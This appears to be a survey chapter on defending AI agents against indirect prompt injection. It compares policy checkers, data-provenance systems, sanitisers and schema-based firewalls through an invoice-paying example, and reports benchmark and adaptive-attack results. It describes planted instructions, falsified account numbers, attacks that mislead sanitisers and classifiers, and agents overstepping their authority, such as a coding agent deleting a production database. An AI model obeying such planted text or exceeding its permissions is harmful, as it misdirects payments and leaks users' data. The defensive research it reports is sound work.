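*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections. First, Conseca's guarantee assumes that the model drafting the policy is safe. Second, the agent still reads everything, so planted text can lead it through steps that the policy allows individually but that do harm together. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise the problem of checking actions singly, giving the example of an agent that floods inboxes with individually harmless emails. The joinery has some protection from a technical limit, because its bank credential caps the day's total however many payments the policy allows.

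### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Progent and Conseca check what an agent tries to do, but they don't prevent it from being misled. CaMeL, a 2025 system that shares two designers with AgentDojo, also keeps outside text out of the planning. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes as a Python program. Another model reads the emails and web pages, but it has no tools and cannot change the program. A custom interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

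For the joinery, the program might go through the invoices, have the reading model extract the supplier and amount from each, fetch the account number from the register, and pay. A planted sentence cannot add a step because the planning model never reads it. If the program did take an account number from an email, a record of that origin would accompany the number into the payment call, and the policy could refuse the payment because of it. Progent checks the number without any record of its origin. The policy could not refuse an amount just for coming from an email, since the amount has to come from there, so the joinery would still want its £3,000 cap.

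Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the loss in completed tasks should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

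The CaMeL paper shows that information can still leak through the isolation indirectly, via side effects of how the program runs. Neither CaMeL nor Progent prevents an email from making the assistant give the owner a false summary, because all of these checks apply to actions and a misleading summary involves none.

The table sets the three systems side by side.

| | Progent | Conseca | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
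| Guarantee | Permissions cannot grow without approval | No action falls outside a policy drafted from trusted context | Outside text cannot change the plan, and policies can depend on where data came from |
| Main gap | Harm within the permitted actions | Poor drafting, and harm spread over several permitted actions | Indirect leaks |
| Reported cost | Little loss of utility with GPT-4o, much more with a weak model | 12.0 of 20 tasks completed, against 14.0; drafting can take seconds | 77% of tasks completed, against 84%; nearly three times the tokens |
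| Fitting to an existing agent | A few lines of code, or a proxy with no change to the agent | Hooks before each action, and a choice of trusted context | A rewrite |

Progent is the easiest to add, but its proxy has a gap of the kind McCann warned about. The proxy checks only the calls that pass through it, so calls to the agent's built-in tools go unchecked unless the developer adds Progent to the agent's own code. Tsai and Bagdasarian say Conseca needs few changes to an agent's planner, but Narisetty and colleagues class it as unsuitable for an unmodified agent.

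A firm like the joinery, with a few tools and rules that rarely change, gets most of the benefit from checking each payment call against fixed rules before it runs. CaMeL makes more sense for a developer building a new agent that has to combine private data with text from strangers.

### An independent attack on Progent

Most of the figures above come from the systems' own designers, who tested mainly against static attacks. Shi and colleagues did try three adaptive attacks on Progent, aimed at the model that revises the policy, and report that attack success rose only marginally. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security firm LaunchSafe, repeated the test independently in 2026 with a different model and their own attack.

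They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and as the policy writer. They took the first eight user tasks from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace suites and paired each with every attack goal in its suite. They left out the travel suite because the small model got stuck in very long loops there. Each pair ran without a defence, with Progent against AgentDojo's standard attack, and with Progent against a hand-written attack designed to persuade the policy writer to allow the malicious call. Progent was free to widen its own policy. They ran the whole study three times and report the averages:

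| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Attack success, mean** | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| **Utility under attack, mean** | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut attack success to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The results also varied little between runs.

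The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the attacks there failed even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues examined one of these runs and found that the model had read the planted instruction but just answered the user's question. Excluding the workspace suite, the means are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. The adaptive attack did better than the standard one only in banking, where the ranges of the two results overlap.

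The adaptive attack's lower overall score calls for caution. Narisetty and colleagues think that wording meant to reassure the policy writer also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. The low score may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tested only one attack template, and did not test attacks optimised with access to the model's internals or attacks that use only actions the policy already allows. Progent's own designers say it offers no protection against the latter. The study has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe is building its own security tools on the same principle.

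The drawbacks were much greater than in the original tests. Utility under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% on workspace, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A 7B model writes poor policies, so a stronger one would probably lose less utility. The test is modest evidence that a check outside the model is more robust than a filter designed to recognise attacks, and better evidence that a badly drafted policy reduces utility and increases the number of model calls.

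### What products and developers do

Commercial agents mostly use simpler methods. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 products as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Sixteen let users set a scope, such as the folders or networks the agent may use. Fifteen prompt the user for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept written policies. None has users label which data to trust, although researchers have published several designs that depend on such labels.

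Each of the common methods tends to fail in its own way. Scopes tend to grow, because every click on "always allow" widens them and nothing narrows them again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a configuration that gave it write access to live systems during development work. Written policies are usually in plain English, and the agent's own model interprets them. Formal policies would be firmer, but most users cannot write them, and models that try leave things out. In the AgentSpec system, model-written rules covered only about 71% of what was needed.

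The IBM developers often reduced risk by limiting what their agents could do. Fifteen of the 35 replaced some of the agent's choices with predetermined steps or fixed formats, eight limited its tools or how it could use them, and seven had users confirm or revise its actions. One developer's rule was that an agent that can read a confidential sales database must never pass the data to Google Search. Either tool is harmless alone, so rules for each tool separately would not prevent the leak.

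Twelve developers described a trade-off between such limits and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering cost. Ten had trouble assessing the risks, partly because they had no agreed right answers to test against. Lee and colleagues interviewed only people at one company who had already worked on these risks, so developers elsewhere may well do less about them.

### Approval fatigue and Claude Code's auto mode

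Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users could avoid these requests by using a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to maintain, or by turning them off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

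According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented. Some of that difference must come from people who wanted a different plan, but it still suggests that approval works better when the question is rare and about something the user cares about. The joinery's owner will read one question about a new supplier more carefully than 40 questions about opening emails.

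Auto mode hands most of these decisions to a second model. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes this model as a classifier that evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. Users' permission rules still run first, except for some very broad ones. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a fast first stage blocks when in doubt, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flags. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* reports that the classifier does not see tool results, so text planted in a web page cannot reach it directly.

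BestHub also reports that in Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests from inside the company. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Auto mode is therefore much safer than switching off every check, but it may be less safe than reading each request carefully, and Anthropic does not recommend it where the risk has to be zero.

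Auto mode did much worse in a tougher test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a study of 128 system administration scenarios that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The agent carried out many of these actions by editing files, and auto mode did not send those edits to the classifier, so a better classifier would not have stopped them. The rest of the gap between 17% and 81% is harder to interpret because the study chose hard cases on purpose, and these are less common in everyday work.

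### Vague requests and pasted text

A policy drafted from the user's request can be no more precise than the request. "Pay invoice 1187 from the timber merchant" contains almost everything the policy writer needs, but for "Sort out my inbox" it has to guess which actions to allow, and the policy will have to permit a wide range of them to be useful.

Vague requests also make attacks more likely to succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks against particular defences, grouped AgentDojo's banking tasks by how much the user had left to the agent. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open requests, 23.2% on those in between and 13.9% on fully specified ones. The groups are small, but the other suites show broadly the same order. An agent that asks the user what they meant would help with both problems, but the user would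 have to answer an extra question.

Pasted text causes a different problem, because Progent, Conseca and CaMeL all treat the user's request as trusted and build the policy or the plan from it. If the joinery's owner pastes in the attacker's email, the model that drafts the policy treats the planted sentence as part of the owner's instructions. It may write a rule that allows payment to the attacker's account, and the code will enforce that rule. Progent's approval step might not help, because by default the first draft of a policy takes effect without review.

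The fixed rule about registered accounts would still stop the payment, whoever supplied the number. In Progent, a drafted policy cannot override a fixed rule that forbids a call. The rules that protect the firm's money therefore belong among the fixed rules, which the owner writes once. The model can then draft tighter limits for each task.

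## Removing hidden instructions from what the agent reads

The joinery's payment rule takes effect only after a planted sentence has misled the model. An input sanitiser tries to remove the sentence before the model reads it. A general-purpose sanitiser uses a second language model to find text that should not be there, without rules about invoices or any other subject.

### One email, step by step

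Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, test a simple design that they call the Sanitizer, along with a filter for outgoing tool calls. For the joinery's invoice assistant, the Sanitizer would work like this:

1. The agent's model requests an email, and the harness fetches it.
2. The harness sends the email to the sanitising model, together with the owner's request and the arguments of the tool call.
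3. The sanitising model returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the email was safe, and a cleaned version in the same format.
4. The harness adds only the cleaned version to the agent's prompt.

The sanitising model runs again after every tool call. It has instructions to remove any injected text that asks for something unrelated to the user's task, and to leave personal information alone. It needs the user's request because the same sentence can be an attack in one task and ordinary content in another.

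Suppose an email contains the timber merchant's invoice 1187 for £2,400 and a planted instruction to send the supplier list to an outside address. The owner asked the assistant only to pay invoices, so the sanitising model should delete the instruction and keep the invoice. The assistant then pays the merchant.

If the planted sentence instead gave new bank details for the merchant, the sanitising model might well keep it, because the sentence is about paying invoices and the model has no access to the supplier register to check the details.

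In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, around tasks like this, in which the agent needs information from a tool result. One of its attacks changes a value the agent must copy, such as an account number. Attack success stayed high under all eight defences they tested with GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. They did not test a sanitiser of this kind, but it would face the same difficulty, because a false account number does not have to look like an instruction.

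### Block, delete or rewrite

The simplest filter is a classifier that only detects attacks. If it finds one in a tool result, the harness withholds the entire result. *PISmith* (2026) distinguishes such filters from defences that remove the suspicious content and let the agent continue. If a detector blocks the merchant's email, it keeps the invoice from the assistant along with the planted sentence.

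Blocking makes an agent less useful when the detector makes mistakes. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, a widely used detector cut attack success from 57.7% to 8.0% but also halved benign utility, from 83.0% to 41.5%.

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deletes only the passage that looks like an attack. It uses an ordinary language model to check a tool result for an injected instruction and copy out any it finds. Because models often get the spacing or punctuation slightly wrong when they copy text, PromptArmor's code searches the original for the same words in the same order, whatever comes between them, and deletes the match.

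Shi and colleagues compared PromptArmor with two blocking detectors on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. They counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four standard attacks worked:

| Defence | Clean results flagged | Contaminated results missed | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| DeBERTa detector | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
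| DataSentinel detector | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

More than half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 when it acted as an agent, but it missed almost none when its task was to detect them. The wording of the prompt also matters, since PromptArmor did poorly with simpler prompts. Model strength had an effect too. GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4.1, and larger models in the open-weight Qwen3 family generally did better than smaller ones.

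The Sanitizer has the model rewrite the whole tool result without the attack, so it does not depend on finding an exact passage to delete. However, every amount and account number passes through a model that could omit it or get it wrong.

### The Sanitizer's benchmark results

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer on four benchmarks, with the same instructions throughout and GPT-4o as both agent and sanitising model. On AgentDojo they used 949 pairs of user task and attack. Attack success fell from 57.69% to 0, benign utility fell from 83.02% to 74.09%, and utility under attack rose from 50.01% to 69.15%. The other benchmarks gave more mixed results:

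| Benchmark | Attack success, without and with the Sanitizer | Benign utility, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7%, 0.0% | 83.0%, 74.1% |
| ASB | about two-thirds, 16.3% | 72.8%, 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3%, 0.3% | not measured |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1%, 0.0% | 51.7%, 59.1% |

InjecAgent tests attacks that arrive through tools, and τ-bench puts the agent in conversation with a simulated user. A filter would not usually raise benign utility, so the rise on τ-bench suggests that something besides the defence affected the comparison.

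The paper claims "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, but its results show that only for AgentDojo and τ-bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successful attacks on ASB to its scoring, which counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success even if the tool does something harmless. On InjecAgent, the attacks that got through were requests that looked normal for the task. These are good reasons not to read 16.3% as the chance of real harm, but a careful fraudster would also send requests that look normal.

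The loss of utility is also uncertain. The paper's more detailed results give a benign utility of 67.68% with the Sanitizer on AgentDojo, rather than 74.09%, so the loss is either 15 or 9 percentage points.

The Sanitizer more than tripled the running time of AgentDojo's user tasks, from 511 seconds without a defence to 1,697 seconds. The median task also used 2.67 times as many output tokens, because the sanitising model has to write out each tool result again. Its input tokens fell by about half, which is hard to reconcile with a design that adds a model call after every tool result. On the banking and Slack tasks under attack, the Sanitizer was still 2.5 times as fast as CaMeL.

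GPT-4o was already an old model for an agent when the paper came out, and it is far behind current ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with three open-weight agents, one from Meta and two from the Qwen3 family, and attack success stayed below 1% with the Sanitizer. Using a different model to sanitise for GPT-4o also made little difference. These tests show that the result does not depend on one model, but they all use the benchmark's standard attacks. The Sanitizer's confidence in its output was about the same whether or not the tool result contained an attack, which the researchers take as a sign that many of the attacks are easy to spot.

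### When the sanitiser deletes too much

An invoice has to contain text that looks like an instruction, such as "Please pay £2,400 by Friday". If the sanitising model deletes that line, the assistant may have no amount to pay, and the merchant goes unpaid even though nobody attacked the firm.

The Sanitizer made mistakes like this on AgentDojo. In a banking task where the agent had to pay a bill from a text file, it flagged the genuine bill as unsafe. In another, the user had moved house and asked the agent to set up rent payments to a new landlord. A tool returned the user's own account number. Because this number differed from the landlord's, the Sanitizer treated it as a possible attempt to redirect the money and returned an empty result.

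The joinery could run into the second problem whenever its assistant looks up a supplier. If an attacker's email contains one account number and the register contains another, a sanitising model could flag the number from the register and remove the only correct one.

These examples conflict with the paper's error analysis, which reports no false alarms on AgentDojo and 0.47% of attacks missed. The sanitising instructions in the two examples are worded differently from those in the paper's main description, so the figures may come from another version. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also looked at nine user tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In two of these, they blamed the Sanitizer for removing necessary content. In the other seven, the information was still there, and they blamed the agent. Chance could explain some of the seven, but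 the rewritten text may also have made the agent more likely to make mistakes.

A false alarm does less harm if the harness keeps the original text. The joinery's assistant could tell the owner that it had left an invoice unpaid because the sanitiser removed part of the email, and the owner could then read the whole message.

### A harder test on Slack tasks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried to break the Sanitizer and PromptArmor on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They attacked in three stages, moving to the next only where the previous one had failed. They began with one of the benchmark's existing attacks, then used seven fixed templates that rely on deception rather than obvious commands. Finally, a language model that had been told which defence it faced revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures.

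| Attack success added at each stage | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive attacker | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| **Cumulative** | **75.5%** | **30.0%** |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack in the first test, but those attacks existed before it did and have a recognisable style. The same Sanitizer failed in almost a third of cases against an attacker who changes approach. "Perfect security" therefore describes only its performance against the first set of attacks.

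Much of the increase did not require adaptation. In the second stage, fixed templates alone succeeded in one case out of eight, and an attacker can reuse a template without knowing anything about the victim's defence. The paper plays down this result by reporting notable success against the Sanitizer only in the third stage.

The 30% is also cumulative. It is the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked, out of as many as 18 if each round counts as one attempt, and not the share of hostile emails that would get through. An attacker can send the joinery 18 emails for free, though, so this distinction matters less than it might seem. A real attacker would not normally see the sanitiser's explanations, but one who built a copy of the system could get the same feedback. More rounds or a stronger attacking model might push the figure above 30%. Other tasks could also give different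 results, because the Slack suite was the easiest of the four to attack without a defence.

The Sanitizer did much better than PromptArmor overall, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute to its rewriting the result instead of searching it for suspicious passages. But nearly all of the gap comes from templates they wrote, and they were comparing their own defence with a competitor's. In the third stage, the adaptive attacker broke 20% of the cases the Sanitizer had withstood until then and 12.5% of those PromptArmor had withstood, although PromptArmor's few remaining cases were probably harder. An independent replication would be more informative than either figure.

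### Misleading the sanitiser

The sanitising model reads the attacker's text in the same stream as its own instructions, so it is vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the agent it protects. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) explains that injected content can make a detector follow the attacker's instructions instead of its own. DataSentinel is designed to use this weakness to detect injections. It gives the detector a small task with a known answer, next to the text under examination, and treats a wrong answer as a sign that the detector followed instructions in the text instead. Its designers trained the detector to be easier to distract, but in Shi and colleagues' tests it still missed almost half of the contaminated tool results.

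Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe two runs in which an attacker got past the Sanitizer. In one, the Sanitizer's explanation described the planted request as legitimate, and the agent sent a message for the attacker. In the other, the explanation reported that suspicious material had been removed, but the sanitised text still contained the attacker's request, and the agent made a hotel booking the user had not asked for. A reassuring explanation from the Sanitizer therefore does not show that the text is clean.

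The Sanitizer model has no tools, so it can't directly pay anyone or send anything, even if instructions in an email take complete control of it. It also handles one tool result at a time, so text planted in one email can't affect how it cleans the next.

But the agent reads whatever the sanitising model writes, and the agent has a payment tool. A misled sanitiser can pass on the planted sentence or delete the real invoice. In PromptArmor, the code only deletes words from the original, so the model can miss an attack or remove too much, but it cannot add a new sentence. The Sanitizer held up better in the Slack test, but it rewrites the whole result, so a misled model can also add new sentences.

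Neither restriction makes the cleaned text trustworthy, so the joinery still needs its payment rule.

### Sanitising only when it matters

The two sanitisers examine every tool result, although most results never lead to an action that could do harm. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) proposes waiting until the agent is about to do something sensitive, such as sending a message or making a payment. The system then estimates what is driving the action and calls the sanitiser only if a tool result has more influence than the user's request.

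It measures influence by leaving text out. For a proposed action Y, the full context C, and a piece of that context X, the influence of X is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

P is the probability that a model would produce the action. If removing an email makes the action far less likely, the email has a large influence. CausalArmor divides the result by the length of the action so that long and short tool calls are comparable. It flags a tool result S when

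Δ_S > Δ_U − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a threshold, normally set to zero. Raising τ makes the system flag more tool results, until it sanitises everything. Some invented probabilities show how this would work for the joinery, leaving out the division by length, which does not affect the comparison when τ is zero:

| Proposed action | P with everything | P without the owner's request | P without the supplier's email | Influence of request | Influence of email |
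|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the supplier list to an outsider | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| Email the owner a summary of payments | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Pay the merchant's real invoice | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

CausalArmor would flag the email in the first row, where it is an attack, but not in the second. It would also flag the legitimate invoice in the third row, because the assistant can get the amount and invoice number only from the email.

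Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities this test requires. CausalArmor therefore computes them with a smaller open-weight model, normally Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which can score all versions of the context in one batch. In tests with different scoring models, those above 12 billion parameters caught nearly all attacks.

When CausalArmor flags a tool result, it sends the result to a sanitising model, along with the user's request and the definition of the tool the agent wanted to use. It then blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the result and asks the agent to choose again. The agent may already have written that it needs to carry out the planted instruction, and that sentence would otherwise stay in the prompt after the sanitiser removes the instruction. When the reasoning was not blanked out, average attack success rose from 0.29%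 to 1.75%.

Kim and colleagues compared this with running PromptArmor on every tool result. They tested both on AgentDojo with agents newer than GPT-4o, using the benchmark's standard attack and two new templates. The last column gives the highest attack success of the three.

| Agent | Defence | Benign utility | Running time without attacks (no defence = 1) | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
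| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 1.0 | 32.5% |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 2.4 | 0.6% |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.3 | 0.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 89.4% | 1.0 | 19.0% |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.2 | 0.0% |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.3 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 1.0 | 8.9% |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.2 | 0.1% |

CausalArmor was about as secure as PromptArmor and reduced benign utility much less. PromptArmor reduced it by 12 to 16 points, a loss that Shi and colleagues' comparison does not show because they measured utility only under attack. Kim and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the sanitising model throughout, and a stronger model might delete less of what the agent needs.

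All three agents date from 2025 and are no longer the newest. The comparison also leaves out Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer. It still shows how the case for constant sanitising changes as agents improve. Gemini 3 Pro resisted more than 90% of these attacks with no defence, and PromptArmor stopped most of the rest but lowered the agent's benign utility by 15 points.

A defence looks far more worthwhile against a more capable attacker. In DoomArena, another test environment, the attacker is a language model that follows the conversation between the user and a shop's agent and can rewrite the product catalogue as it goes. It succeeded 88.9% of the time against an undefended Gemini 3 Pro. CausalArmor cut this to 3.7% and reduced benign utility only from 73.6% to 71.0%. This attacker adapts to the conversation but, as Kim and colleagues describe it, does not study the defence as the attacker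 in the Slack test did.

Kim and colleagues also derive a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds at any point in a task:

P(success) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

T is the number of steps and M the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the suspicious text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text itself favours the right action over a harmful one. With ten steps and five harmful actions, the bound is about 0.2% if β + γ is 10 but 34% if it is 5. The calculation assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the sanitiser has worked, so it does not cover a sanitiser that an attacker has misled. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own choice of sanitising model and advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

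The measurement removes one tool result at a time, so it could miss influence that several results share. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring groups of results together, which would take more computation.

The savings also depend on the task. On AgentDojo, the user's request usually had more influence than any tool result when nobody was attacking. But the joinery's owner says only "pay this week's invoices", and the emails supply the details. CausalArmor would probably call the sanitiser for most payments, honest or not, so the firm would save time mainly on the assistant's other work. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a fraudulent payment depends on the owner's request and the email in much the same way as a real one.

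## Fitting a sanitiser to one system

An invoice to the joinery contains a supplier, an amount, a due date and a few other short items. A general-purpose sanitiser ignores this structure, but a tailored one is based on the fields a tool should return, the format and range of each value, and the values the task needs. It removes everything else, whether or not it resembles an attack.

### A schema for the joinery's invoices

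Programmers call a list of permitted fields, with a rule for each, a schema. The joinery's could look like this:

| Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Supplier number | A number in the firm's register |
| Invoice number | Up to eight digits |
| Amount | More than 0 and no more than 10,000, with two decimal places |
| Currency | GBP |
| Due date | A date within 90 days of today |
| Account | A six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number |

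Suppliers lay out their invoices differently, so a language model has to read each email and fill in the fields. Ordinary code then drops any field that is not in the schema and any value that breaks the rule for its field, and passes the rest to the assistant.

Suppose the timber merchant's email contains invoice 1187 for £2,400, a remark that Thursday's driver will be late, and a planted instruction to send the supplier list to an outside address. The assistant receives six short values, and the instruction does not reach it because no field can hold it. Even if the planted text fully controls the model that reads the email, that model can pass on only a supplier number, some digits and a date. The Sanitizer, which rewrites the whole email, could pass on the full instruction.

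The schema uses a supplier number because a name is free text, and an attacker could write a sentence where the name should be. The invoice number allows only digits for the same reason. The limit on the amount is more useful against a misread decimal point than against an attacker.

The schema also removes the remark about the driver, which does no harm here. But if the merchant had offered 5% off for payment within a week, the schema would have removed that too, and the firm would have paid the full price.

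### ParseData and CheckTool

The joinery's schema is fixed in advance. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, have the model write a new one for every tool call. They start from the observation that tools return more than an agent needs. An agent that wants an email address may get a full contact record, with a comments field where an attacker can plant instructions. Their first module, ParseData, works in four steps:

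1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the system asks the model what data it expects, in what format, and within what logical limits. An age, for example, should lie between 0 and 120.
2. The harness runs the tool.
3. The model receives the result together with its own specification. It extracts the values it asked for, ignores any instructions in the result, and writes "None" for anything it cannot find.
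4. The agent sees only those values.

The model writes the specification before the result arrives, so text in the result cannot influence what the specification says. But the model also applies the specification, and Yu and colleagues do not describe any code that checks its output. A model misled by planted text could therefore return a sentence where it had asked for a date.

ParseData helps little when the agent needs a long passage, such as an email it has to summarise. For these cases the second module, CheckTool, shows the text to the model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it doesn't, the text goes to the agent unchanged. If it does, the system can reject the text, or ask the model to delete the words that prompted the call and pass on the rest. A legitimate invoice might well fail this test, because "Please pay £2,400" is a valid reason to call the payment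 tool.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open-weight models. These are the results for the strongest of the three standard attacks they used:

| Agent model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| | ParseData | 54.6% | 54.3% | 4.5% |
| | CheckTool | 53.6% | 53.3% | 2.4% |
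| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| | ParseData | 38.1% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
| | CheckTool | 33.0% | 35.1% | 2.3% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| | ParseData | 63.9% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| | CheckTool | 42.3% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

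The two modules together stopped nearly every attack, but they cut the share of tasks Qwen3 completed from five in six to less than half. In a much simpler defence, a model chooses the tools for a task in advance and the agent cannot use any others. This kept benign utility at 65%, 44% and 72% on the three models but let through 6% to 8% of attacks. Yu and colleagues rank the defences by the number of successful attacks per hundred completed tasks. A defence can score well on this measure even if it halves the agent's useful work, as long as almost no attack succeeds.

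They also report that deeper reasoning helps ParseData and hurts CheckTool. They suggest that a model that reasons more has a better understanding of which data to extract, but is also more inclined to mistake normal data for a trigger and delete it. The evidence that deeper reasoning hurts CheckTool is fairly good. CheckTool lowered benign utility by 41 points for Qwen3, which they describe as the deepest reasoner of the three, and by 8 for gpt-oss. The evidence that it helps ParseData is weaker. Qwen3 has the highest score with ParseData, but it also had the highest score without a defence, and ParseData lowered its score by 20 points, against 7 for gpt-oss. Qwen3 did make better use of context. When ParseData could see the whole conversation, Qwen3's benign utility rose by 8 points, while Llama's fell by 12.

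These results all come from comparing three models that differ in much more than how long they reason. A proper test would run one model at several reasoning settings.

A schema need not reduce utility this much. *AgentSys* (2026) describes an agent that hands each tool call to a separate worker, which reads the result in isolation. Only values that fit a schema return to the main agent, and code does the parsing. Attack success was 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on the ASB benchmark, while benign utility was 64.4%, close to the 63.5% of an undefended agent. ParseData may therefore lose utility because of how it extracts the data, not because it restricts the result to a few typed values.

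### Firewalls for a conversation between agents

An invoice arrives once and needs no reply, but a customer has to answer some of a travel agent's questions, which makes them harder to handle. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that plans a trip by talking to a travel company's agent. That agent may try to extract private data, sell unnecessary extras or get the assistant to change the user's calendar.

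Their first design had three parts. An input firewall converted the company's messages into a structured format and removed the sales talk. A data firewall reduced the user's records to what the trip required. A trajectory firewall checked each of the assistant's proposed answers against a set of rules and had the assistant try again if an answer broke one.

To get the rules for the last two, the researchers simulated conversations with honest and malicious travel agents, gave GPT-4 the logs in pairs, and had it write rules that would allow the honest conversations and prevent the malicious ones. They could later refine the rules with new pairs.

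They tested this design with GPT-4o, running each combination of assistant and attack 40 times. The unprotected assistant leaked medical data in 70% of runs. Instructions to stay on task and share no more than necessary reduced this to 35%, and the data and trajectory firewalls reduced it to 0%. Attempts to delete calendar entries outside the trip dates fell from 45% to 22% and then to 0%.

Upselling was harder to prevent. Under pressure from a malicious agent, the assistant with instructions alone bought an average of 1.35 extra packages per trip. The data and trajectory firewalls cut this to 0.85, rules drawn from more users cut it to 0.50, and the input firewall cut it to 0.40. With an honest travel agent and no firewall, the average was 0.18.

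The input firewall in that design relied on a language model alone, and Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might mislead it. Their 2026 revision drops the trajectory firewall and adds a check in code to the input firewall, now called the Language Converter. In their example, a travel agent offers two Berlin hotels, asks for the user's budget, and asks who the user's employer is, supposedly to find a corporate discount. A model turns the message into fields and values. Code then keeps the prices, star ratings and dates, because they have the right types, and the question about the budget, because the schema has a field for it. It drops the promised savings and the question about the employer, which have no fields.

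Hotel names are free text and could contain anything, so the assistant never reads them. Code replaces each name with a label such as "hotel_1". The assistant books hotel_1, and code puts the real name back into the outgoing message.

A model drafts this schema from honest conversations alone. It lists the kinds of information that come up and, where possible, all the values each kind can take. A person can then review the draft and remove fields that would help an attacker, such as a general request for the user's details.

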